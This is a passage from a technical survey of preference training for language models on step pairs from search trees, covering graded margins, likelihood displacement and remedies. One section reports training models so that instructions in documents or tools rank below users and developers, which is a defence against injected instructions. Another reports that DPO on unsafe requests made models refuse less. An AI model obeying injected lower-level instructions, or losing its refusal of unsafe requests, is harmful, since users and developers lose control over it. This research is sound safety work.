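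The statistics are also weaker than they look. The paper reports a score of 64.2 per cent for the untrained model, which is impossible for the single deterministic run on 150 problems it describes. The nearest possible scores are 64.0 and 64.7 per cent. The significance tests compare only three training runs per setting, so the reported t-statistics of 14.6 to 18.6 correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.003 to 0.005, not below 0.0001 as the paper states. None of the corrected p-values meets the paper's adjusted threshold of 0.0024. The gains may still be real, since they are all in the same direction.

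The judge adds its own noise. When it scored 200 solutions five times each, the scores for a solution had a standard deviation of 0.087. If those errors are independent, the judge would put two solutions whose true utilities differ by 0.1 in the wrong order about 21 per cent of the time. The recorded gap was below 0.15 in 43 per cent of the execution pairs. Noise alone would also spread the scores of eight equally good solutions over a range of about 0.25, compared with an average range of 0.295 in the data. The utilities have an overall correlation of 0.85 with quality, but many of the differences between strategies on a single problem could be due to chance.

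### How many comparisons a score saves

The same paper claims that graded scores reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of order $K\log K$, where $K$ is the number of solutions per problem. For eight solutions, the claimed reduction is about 24-fold.

The claimed factor comes from comparing how many graded and binary labels are needed to rank $K$ solutions. With graded labels, $K$ scores are enough, because a program can then sort the solutions. The count for binary labels is based on the assumption that someone draws pairs at random, with repeats, until every possible pair has come up. That takes on the order of $K^2\log K$ draws, and dividing by $K$ gives the factor.

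The size of the saving depends on this way of choosing comparisons. The table gives the number of noiseless comparisons for eight solutions.

| Method | Comparisons | Ratio to eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws until all 28 pairs have appeared | 110 on average | 14 |
| Random draws until the ranking is certain | 73 on average | 9 |
| Each pair once | 28 | 3.5 |
| Sorting | 16 at most | 2 |
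| Finding only the best solution | 7 | 0.9 |

Random draws settle the ranking before all the pairs have appeared, because it is enough to compare each solution with the one ranked just below it. Sorting needs far fewer comparisons, about $K\log K$, because it uses earlier results to choose the next one. This reduces the saving from scores to a factor of order $\log K$. The team concedes this in an appendix, but replies that labels usually arrive in batches, so comparisons can't be chosen one at a time. A batch can still include each pair exactly once. The last row applies to the strategy pairs, which require knowing only the best solution, and it shows no saving from scores.

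Noise weakens the claim further. Once the team allows for errors in the judge's scores, its bound for graded labels rises from $NK$ to $NK\log K$ plus a noise term, where $N$ is the number of problems. The $NK\log K$ term alone matches the order of sorting with perfect comparisons. Noisy comparisons also have to be repeated, so the result doesn't make binary labels more efficient than graded ones, but the factor of $K\log K$ no longer follows.

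The baseline in the theory also differs from the one in the experiments. Marking eight solutions right or wrong takes eight labels, as does scoring them. With a quarter of the data, where a saving in samples should matter most, the graded method had the lower win rate.

### Margins from a syntax tree

*LearNAT* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the label, and its pairs do come from a search tree. The task is to turn a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. At each step, the model states a simpler sub-question and writes the SQL for it.

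A program checks each piece of SQL against a reference query, so the search needs neither rollouts nor a judge. The program parses the piece into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the query's parts and how they nest, and compares it with the reference query's tree. If the piece doesn't belong to the reference query, or repeats what earlier steps have covered, the search abandons the branch. Otherwise, the reward $R$ is the similarity between the reference query and all the SQL written so far. It combines the overlap in parts with the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other.

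On the training questions of BIRD, a collection of database problems, a single chain of reasoning found a valid breakdown 59.1 per cent of the time, and ordinary Monte Carlo tree search found one 71.6 per cent of the time. Syntax guidance raised the rate to 78.0 per cent and used 60 per cent fewer tokens than the ordinary search. Showing the model its earlier successes as examples raised it further, to 80.0 per cent after three rounds.

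Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the successful paths, then trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect steps that follow the same earlier steps. Their loss is DPO with the reward gap, $R_w-R_l$, as an offset. The ablation replaced only this loss. The scores are the percentage of generated queries that return the right result, on BIRD and on Spider, a second collection that supplied no training data.

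| Preference training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 53.7 | 80.9 |
| IPO | 53.7 | 81.3 |
| Binary DPO | 56.6 | 85.1 |
| DPO with the graded offset | 58.1 | 86.4 |

Binary DPO accounts for 2.9 of the 4.4 points gained on BIRD and 4.2 of the 5.5 gained on Spider. Grading the labels adds the other 1.5 points on BIRD, or roughly 23 of its 1,534 development questions, and the other 1.3 on Spider, or roughly 13 of 1,034. Differences of this size could arise by chance between two training runs. However, the graded version was ahead in all seven difficulty bands across the two tests, and its lead was largest on BIRD's hardest questions, where it scored 42.4 per cent against the binary version's 37.5.

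On BIRD, IPO was no better than fine-tuning alone. This suggests that a finite margin isn't enough by itself to improve on fine-tuning, although IPO might have done better with a different $\beta$.

It is less clear what the offset measures, because the method section assigns rewards only to steps that fit the reference query, and rejected steps don't fit. If a rejected step counts as zero, the offset equals the similarity reached so far and is largest for late steps, even when the mistake is small. If the program instead scores both steps the same way, most of the earlier progress cancels and the offset reflects the step itself.

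### Margins between instruction levels

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, varied only the offset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. The sources have five levels, numbered from 0: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and text from documents or tools. The chosen answer obeys the higher-ranking level $i$, and the rejected answer obeys the lower-ranking level $j$. The roughly 8,700 training examples include 2,000 harmless prompts, with an offset of zero, to discourage needless refusals.

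The two graded versions set the offset by

$$\Delta_{\text{linear}}=0.3\,(j-i),\qquad \Delta_{\text{bilateral}}=0.3\,(j-i)(4-i).$$

The linear offset depends only on the distance between the levels, while the bilateral offset also grows with the rank of the instruction being contradicted. Both offsets are 0.3 when a web page contradicts the user. When it contradicts the platform's rules, the linear offset is 1.2 and the bilateral offset is 4.8. At a margin of zero, the bilateral offset gives the first conflict a gradient weight of 0.57 and the second 0.99, whereas binary DPO gives both 0.5.

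| Offset | Conflicts resolved correctly | The same conflicts as plain text | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (binary DPO) | 81.4 | 79.0 | 12.0 |
| Linear | 71.9 | 84.3 | 2.4 |
| Bilateral | 83.8 | 79.3 | 5.7 |

The plain-text version of the prompt lacks the markers that separate the levels. On marked conflicts, the linear offset lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points and the bilateral offset raised it by 2.4, so the choice of grade mattered more than having one. Both offsets reduced refusals of harmless prompts by at least half.

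The bilateral offset is also much larger, averaging 1.95 over the ten possible pairs of levels, compared with 0.6 for the linear offset. Bolliger and Jäger did not test a constant offset of 1.95 on every conflict, which would have shown whether the bilateral version gained from its grading or simply from its size. Size alone would be an odd explanation, since performance first falls and then rises as the average offset grows. They trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

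Here the grade comes from a rule that ranks the sources. It has no sampling noise and doesn't measure how well either answer is written. A grade based on a noisy node value could easily do worse.

### Using the gaps to filter and order pairs

Scores can also influence training without appearing in the loss. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS*, used value gaps to decide which tree pairs to keep and when to train on them. Their method, AlphaLLM-CPL, keeps a pair of siblings or of whole answers only if the two values differ by more than a threshold. It then sorts the pairs before each pass through the data by

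$$w=r_g+0.5\,p_g.$$

Here $r_g$ is the gap in total reward, and $p_g$ is the log-probability that the current policy gives the chosen text minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The program rescales both to the range 0 to 1. To avoid training on one prompt for too long, it takes the top pair from every prompt, then the second pair from every prompt, and so on.

For the three siblings, A over C comes first because it has the widest gap in value. The other two pairs have equal gaps, so the reference policy's probabilities decide their order. The policy already prefers B to C, so B over C comes second. A over B comes last because it is the only pair the policy has in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues intend this order, arguing that clear examples should come early.

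The experiment compared sorted and shuffled training on the same pairs, using ordinary DPO for both. The scores are percentage accuracies after one and two passes.

| Model and test | Shuffled, 1 pass | Shuffled, 2 passes | Sorted, 1 pass | Sorted, 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 32.4 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 54.8 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 33.1 |

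The second pass lowered accuracy for every model when the pairs were shuffled and raised it for every model when they were sorted. This is good evidence that order matters, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. The evidence about graded scores is more limited because the order also depends on the policy's probabilities. In an ablation with Mistral 7B, sorting by the reward gap alone worked better than sorting by the policy's probabilities alone, and combining the two worked best. Each figure is also the best of several checkpoints, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates.

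Sibling pairs also stabilised training. Mistral's accuracy fluctuated and then declined when it was trained on 59,000 pairs of whole answers. Adding 10,000, 30,000 and finally 47,000 sibling pairs made training progressively more stable and the model more accurate, though this also increased the total amount of data.

#### What to do with small gaps

A threshold discards pairs with close scores, which may waste useful text. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of chat answers scored by a language model. These pairs don't come from search trees. When the team trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, pairs with wide score gaps gave the best results and those with narrow gaps gave the worst.

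MixDPO runs DPO on the wide-gap pairs, from widest to narrowest, then ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers of the 7,387 closest pairs. GPT-4.1 judged the results.

| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

The figures are win rates in per cent. MixDPO was much better on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.8 points worse on Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts. With Mistral 7B, it gained 2.5 points on the length-adjusted measure and 0.2 on Arena-Hard.

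The team tested what the closest pairs contributed by following the same first stage with DPO on those pairs, fine-tuning on their chosen answers, or no further training. Fine-tuning gave the highest length-adjusted win rate. But it never uses the rejected answers, so the result shows that the chosen answers are useful text, not that the comparisons contain useful information. Fine-tuning on chosen answers from wide-gap pairs might have worked equally well.

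Moving more pairs from DPO to fine-tuning removed most of the benefit. The default method fine-tunes on pairs with a gap below 0.5. Raising that limit to 1 cut the length-adjusted win rate from 14.4 to 6.5 per cent. Raising it to 1.5, which sends about half the data to fine-tuning, cut the win rate to 3.8 per cent, close to the model's 3.7 per cent before preference training.

In a search tree, this approach would also need a minimum value for the chosen step, as in STAIR. With a limit of 0.3, B over C counts as a close pair, so without that minimum the program would fine-tune on B.

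### The case for binary labels

Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018) argue in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* that replacing numerical scores with preferences in search loses information about the size of differences, but may also remove the biases of the absolute scale. People often find it easier to say which of two states is better than to put a number on either, and a hand-made scoring formula can order states correctly while getting the distances between them wrong.

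Training on graded labels depends on the judge's scale as well as its ranking. For example, a judge that marks middling work harshly might report the square of each success rate, giving A, B and C scores of 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. The order and every binary label stay the same, but the two gaps, which were both 0.25, become 0.31 and 0.19. A regression loss with $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=1$ would then multiply the odds of A against B by 23 and those of B against C by 7, instead of multiplying both by 12. A judge may also spread its marks widely on easy problems and bunch them together on hard ones, in which case a model trained with a graded loss would learn mostly from the easy problems.

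Joppen and colleagues tested their idea on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. Both versions of the search used the same formula to estimate the distance to the solution. Ordinary search used the estimates as numbers. The preference version tried two moves at each state and recorded only which one led to the better estimate.

When both methods used their best settings, ordinary search won somewhat more often if it could simulate no more than about 1,000 moves per turn. Above that, the preference version was usually slightly ahead. It was also less sensitive to its settings. At the 80th percentile of all settings, it performed close to its best, while ordinary search fell well short of its best and seemed to get stuck on poor solutions. However, with large amounts of computation and untuned settings, the preference version improved more slowly,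 perhaps because comparing two moves at every state makes each round of search require much more computation.

The comparison used a small puzzle and tested how a search uses scores, not how a language model learns from them. Its result still fits the argument that the order of scores can be more reliable than the scores themselves. This argument applies best to a judge's marks, which have no natural unit, whereas a gap of 0.25 between success rates always means 25 more correct answers per hundred rollouts. The main problem with success rates is sampling noise, and a binary label does not help when noise reverses the order.

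Binary labels also can't correct a judge's bias. If the judge scores longer solutions higher, a long wrong solution may beat a short correct one, and the label is wrong whether or not it includes the score gap.

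## Why training can lower the probability of the preferred step

DPO training can make the chosen step less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls and the margin grows, but the average log-probability of the chosen texts goes down. As the chosen and rejected texts become less likely, other texts become more likely, and these may be better or worse than either.

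### A wider margin with less of both

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin. The loss can therefore fall either because the chosen step gains probability or because both steps lose probability and the rejected one loses it faster. The table compares two policies that training on A over B might produce, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of A over B | Success rate |
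|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| First | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The second policy has the lower loss, although A has lost a third of its probability and most of the gain has gone to C, the worst step. Adding the pair A over C would counteract this, because the second policy's margin on that pair is −0.13. But a real state has many possible next steps that the search never sampled, and no pair keeps their probabilities from rising.

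### Independent scores always favour the chosen token

The loss permits this outcome, but that doesn't explain why training would move towards it. To choose a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. The log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is therefore the difference between their logits. If training could adjust each logit separately, a pair would raise the chosen token's logit by some amount $\delta$, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the rest alone. For a small update, the chosen token's log-probability would change by

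$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)=\delta\,\big[1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)\big],$$

which is always positive. Treating the siblings as single tokens, A over B gives a change of $1.1\delta$ for A, $-0.9\delta$ for B and $0.1\delta$ for C. Larger updates also raise the chosen token, since its exponential grows by the largest factor.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends this to many comparisons. If texts don't influence one another, an update raises a text's probability when that text wins more of its comparisons than the current policy predicts. At the start of training, the policy gives each text in a pair an even chance of winning. If the data includes all three sibling pairs, A wins both of its comparisons and its probability rises, B wins one of two and its probability stays the same, and C loses both and its probability falls.

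### One hidden state for all the tokens

In a real model the logits aren't independent. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Changing the hidden state moves all the logits at once.

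Suppose there are three tokens, and training updates only the hidden state.

| Token | Output vector | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Rejected | (0.9, −1) | 0.1 |
| Third | (0, 1) | 0.3 |

The fastest way to widen the margin is to move the hidden state along the chosen vector minus the rejected one, which is (0.1, 1). The first entry is small because the two tokens' vectors have nearly the same first entry, so the difference points almost exactly in the direction of the third token's vector.

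A token's log-probability rises if its output vector lies further along this direction than the average output vector does. The average, weighted by probability, is (0.69, 0.2). The rate of change for the chosen token is then

$$(1-0.69)\times0.1+(0-0.2)\times1=-0.169.$$

The same calculation gives −1.179 for the rejected token and 0.731 for the third. The gap between the chosen and rejected tokens widens at a rate of 1.01, as the loss requires, but both lose probability. Once the hidden state has moved by the full vector (0.1, 1), the probabilities are 0.44 for the chosen token, 0.03 for the rejected token and 0.54 for the third.

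The example leaves out updates to the output vectors, which would raise the chosen token's probability. The gain would be $1-0.6+0.1=0.5$, as with independent logits, multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state. The hidden state that produces these probabilities is about (2.26, 1.57), so the gain would be 3.8, compared with the 0.169 lost. Displacement would need the hidden state to respond about 22 times as strongly as the output vectors. That is plausible in a large network, where every layer below the output shapes the hidden state, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

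### Overlapping gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, state the general condition. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected texts' log-probabilities. A small DPO update changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how far the gradients of the chosen and rejected texts overlap. The chosen text loses probability when the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected text loses probability when the overlap is below $\|g_l\|^2$. In the three-token example, the overlap is 0.305, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 0.136 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 1.484, so both tokens lose probability. If the chosen gradient were longer than the rejected one, a large overlap could make both probabilities rise. Yuan and colleagues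 call this coupling "gradient entanglement".

A chosen text that already has a very high probability under the policy tends to have a small gradient, because its probability has little room to rise. This makes it easier to meet the condition under which training lowers that probability.

Two solutions can also overlap after they diverge. For example, one may have "17 × 6 = 102" and the other "17 × 6 = 112", with the same words following both. The text before the products cancels, and training raises the probability of the correct product. Yuan and colleagues show that training can also make the later words less likely in the chosen solution, if the policy assigns them a higher probability after the correct product than after the wrong one.

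The loss on each repeated word is small, but the losses add up. If the policy gives the correct number a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3, the logit formula gives a gain of 0.7 at the fork. Assuming only one alternative word, a repeated word with a probability of 0.9 after the correct number and 0.7 after the wrong one loses 0.04, so eighteen such words would outweigh the gain.

To test this, the team trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer's probability rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", fell when both continued with the same word, "sentiment", and fell more when both continued with a longer shared phrase.

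### Tests with a single token

In 2024, Razin and colleagues found displacement even without repeated words. They used statements from the Persona dataset, and a model agreed or disagreed with each one in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten different prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

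| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

When models were trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. But training them to prefer "No" to "Never" made tokens meaning "yes" more likely in both OLMo and Gemma, and training Llama to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely. The three-token example suggests that this happens because the two tokens in each pair are similar in meaning. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one output vector from the other removes most of that shared meaning, and the remainder can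 point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

Kim and colleagues found that a single update on one pair made the chosen text more likely and the rejected one less likely, as their theorem predicts. It also made a text similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely. One update on a whole dataset, however, made many chosen texts less likely, which they attribute to similar texts in different pairs affecting one another. These findings are compatible with Razin and colleagues' result, because Razin and colleagues recorded the lowest point of a longer run, and their theory also allows other pairs to make displacement worse.

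Search trees produce many related preference pairs. The same step can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, and a phrase preferred at one fork can be rejected at the next.

### A score for risky pairs

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the policy predicts each token of the chosen text, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected text. Then

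$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score means that the texts are more similar and that more displacement is expected. The formula has the same structure as the condition for gradient overlap, but it uses hidden states, which take much less compute to obtain than gradients because they need only one forward pass per text. It simplifies an exact expression in which every pair of hidden states has its own coefficient. The team set all the coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice.

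They scored every pair in two chat datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen texts lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen texts gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other (edit distance) did not predict displacement. But chat data probably contains fewer near-copies than search trees, where siblings may differ by one digit, so edit distance could still be a warning sign there.

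Length distorts the raw score. If all the hidden states were the same unit vector, a 10-token chosen text and a 20-token rejected one would score $200-100=100$, while swapping the two would give $200-400=-200$. A normalised version uses averages instead of sums and gives zero in both cases. For a path pair, the shared steps should count as part of the prompt, since they add nothing to the gradient.

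### Training a model to refuse less

Displacement did real damage in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two answers to each unsafe request from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse such requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals became the chosen answers. When both answers or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one. The team then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

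The training was meant only to make the models refuse more often, but they refused less. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, with similar falls on held-out prompts. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", probability shifted to the opposite kind of answer. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers did similar damage.

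Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. The discarded pairs mostly contained two answers of the same kind.

### Are siblings at risk?

Sibling steps seem to be risky pairs because they follow the same text, come from the same policy and often attempt the same thing in slightly different words. Sampling at a low temperature makes them more alike, and deduplication removes only the closest copies. The pair A over B may also resemble a pair of refusals if both steps are reasonable and one only succeeds more often.

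The claim that training can lower the probability of the preferred step is inferred from theory and from tests on other kinds of text. Step pairs will probably do less harm because the comparison stops at the end of the step, so fewer repeated words follow the point where the texts differ. Continuation pairs lack this protection. Displacement may also be harmless if the probability goes to another wording of the same good step. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics because few answers are correct, but a sound intermediate step usually has many acceptable wordings.

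In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, merge equivalent steps into a tree and select short correct paths as the chosen answers. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in 1,000 preference pairs during DPO training. Both probabilities fell in 75.4 per cent of pairs and both rose in 21.2 per cent. The chosen answer's probability rose while the rejected answer's fell in only 3.4 per cent.

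These figures come from pairs of whole answers in which the chosen answer was shorter. The longer rejected answer contributes more tokens to the gradient, which probably made it more common for the probabilities of both answers to fall. The figures show that displacement can be widespread in reasoning data, but they don't give a rate for sibling steps. The accuracy gains from sibling pairs in *Chain of Preference Optimization* suggest that any displacement there was either helpful on balance or outweighed by other effects of training. Recording the chosen steps' average log-probability alongside the margin during training would show whether displacement occurs on a particular dataset.

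### Does grading cure it?

Graded losses that depend only on the margin can't remove the problem. For any loss $\mathcal L(m)$, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\mathcal L'(m)\,\beta\,(g_w-g_l).$$

The label affects only $\mathcal L'(m)$, a single number. It can change the size of the update, and reverse its direction once the margin passes a finite target, but the bracketed term is the same as in binary DPO. For this reason, Razin and colleagues' analysis covers IPO and REBEL. They repeated the single-token and CHES tests with IPO and got similar results.

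A target does limit how far the policy moves. The table continues the three-token example until the margin reaches its target, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Target margin | Chosen | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

A target of 0.50, the gap in node values between A and C, would reduce the chosen token's probability to nearly zero. If the step were fifty tokens long, the change would be spread across them, so each token's probability would change much less.

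Grading helps most when similar texts have similar scores. If both texts in a pair have the same score, the regression loss has a target of zero, so the pair produces no gradient at the start of training. If the refusal experiment had scored all refusals equally, most of its pairs would have had no effect. But two steps that differ only by one wrong digit can have very different node values, and a graded loss would produce a large gradient on that pair.

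Across a dataset, grading can also change the direction of the combined update, because it changes how much each pair contributes. Whether that reduces displacement depends on which pairs contribute more.

### Giving the chosen text more weight

Most remedies change the balance between the two gradients. If the loss weights the chosen gradient by $d_w$ and the rejected one by $d_l$, Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen text to rise becomes

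$$g_w\cdot g_l<\frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2.$$

DPO has a ratio of 1, while the three-token example needs a ratio above 2.24.

#### A likelihood term

The simplest change adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen text to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x).$$

This adds $\lambda$ to $d_w$ and leaves $d_l$ unchanged. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, any $\lambda$ above 0.062 would raise the chosen token's probability in the example. Pan and colleagues adopted the combination from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper, and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Their pairs favoured short correct answers but did not come from merged trees.

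| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.4 |
| DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 55.8 | 92.8 |

The scores are accuracies in per cent. DPO alone lowered accuracy, and the added term turned this into a small gain on both tests. In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term also stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering raised the rate further.

The likelihood term also raises the probability of the shared beginning of a path pair, for which the comparison provides no evidence, and it can raise the probability of the rejected text. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on corrected versions of its own wrong answers, and the wrong answers also became more likely because they shared most of their text with the corrections. This ordinary fine-tuning also steadily worsened the model's instruction following, while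 DPO on the same data did not. The fine-tuning runs did not include DPO, so a small likelihood term added to DPO may do less damage.

#### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, a method that Pal and colleagues published in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen text has become less likely than under the reference policy. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m-\lambda\max\big[0,\,-\log\rho(y_w)\big]\Big),$$

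where $\rho$ is again the factor by which training has multiplied the text's probability. While the penalty is active, the ratio of weights is $1+\lambda/\beta$, so the three-token example needs a $\lambda$ above 0.124. Above the reference probability the penalty vanishes and the ordinary DPO update takes over. In the example that update would push the chosen token down again, so its probability would hover near the starting value instead of rising.

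The problem can be milder on real datasets, since training on other pairs may also raise the probability of the chosen text. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise forum posts. The chosen summaries became less likely under DPO and more likely under DPO-Positive and three other losses that include a likelihood term. This test measured probabilities, which are a weaker guide than the quality of the summaries the trained models write.

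#### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the weight on the rejected text instead:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-f\,\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad 0<f<1.$$

The factor $f$ can stay fixed or change during training. The ratio of weights is $1/f$, so $f$ must be below 0.45 for the chosen token's probability to rise in the three-token example. At $f=0.4$ it rises slowly, but the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens widens at 0.30 times the basic step, compared with 1.01 under DPO.

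Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the gradients overlap in the usual way. Compared with a DPO update, both the gain in the chosen text's log-probability and the loss in a smoothed measure of correct rankings are proportional to $1-f$. They recommend values of $f$ close to 1, which give up little of the margin. At $f=0.9$, however, the chosen token in the example would still fall, at a rate of 0.138 instead of 0.169.

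In the DPO-Shift experiments, the gradients of the chosen and rejected texts overlapped positively in 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs, measured on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. A smaller $f$ helps the chosen text in these pairs. The chosen text would lose probability under DPO in fewer of them, because that requires the overlap to exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B did better when trained with DPO-Shift than with DPO, both on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and in direct comparisons of answers.

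DPO-Shift has the same side effect on path pairs as a likelihood term. The shared beginning of the two paths no longer cancels in the loss, so training pushes up its probability in proportion to $1-f$. Step pairs avoid this because the shared text is already in the prompt.

#### Classifying instead of ranking

Lin and Han argue that relative ranking is the wrong goal when answers are either right or wrong. Being better than a wrong answer isn't enough, so training should make the right answer more likely in absolute terms. In their DPO runs the chosen answers' implicit reward stopped growing while that of the rejected answers fell sharply. They replace the comparison with two separate classifications:

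$$\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(y_l)\big).$$

The first term is small only if the chosen answer has become more likely than it was under the reference policy. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and both weights are one half, so the first update is identical to DPO's. If the implicit rewards later reach −1 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.73 for the chosen answer and 0.05 for the rejected one. This strongly favours raising the chosen answer's probability, whereas DPO would still weight the two gradients equally.

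The version in their main results weakens this correction because it subtracts a running average of all the implicit rewards from each one before classifying it. If every pair had implicit rewards of −1 and −3, the average would be −2, and both weights would be 0.27. The ratio would then be 1, as in DPO, so this version would not correct a fall common to all the pairs.

This version used 4,000 corrected answers and improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by an average of 6.2 per cent on mathematics and other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, wrote the corrections, so the gain is partly due to its help.

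The argument fits pairs from a checker better than pairs from node values. A proof assistant can mark a tactic as valid or invalid, but success rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 don't divide into right and wrong unless someone chooses a cut-off, and B could fall on either side of it.

### Filtering against close negatives

Discarding pairs whose steps are similar removes the cause of displacement without changing the loss, but it can also remove the most informative pairs. Two steps that differ in one digit isolate the error, and in earlier experiments, rejected answers worked better when they were neither hopeless nor nearly correct. Lin and Han kept their pairs close by instructing Gemini to change only the faulty steps and discarding corrections that altered too much, and their results show that training on close pairs can work well.

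The conflict arises partly because "close" can mean similar in text or similar in outcome. Most of the damaging pairs in the refusal experiment contained two answers of the same kind, so they provided little training signal about refusing. A pair that differs by an arithmetic slip has similar text but different outcomes. Requiring a minimum gap in node value would remove many pairs of the first kind and keep those of the second, but training on the remaining pairs could still lower the probability of the preferred step. For those pairs, adding a likelihood term seems more sensible than discarding them.

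Unlike an ordinary dataset of pairs, a search tree also offers a choice of which step to reject. If several siblings are clearly worse than the chosen step, the program can reject the one with the lowest normalised CHES and keep the fork in the training data. Razin and colleagues suggest using CHES to select distinct pairs from a pool of candidates, but they tested it only as a filter on existing pairs.

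## Repeating search and training

After training on pairs from a search tree, the policy can run the next search, which should then start from better steps. In each round of Xie and colleagues' method, the current policy searches on a new batch of questions, a program pairs the highest- and lowest-valued siblings, and DPO updates the policy.

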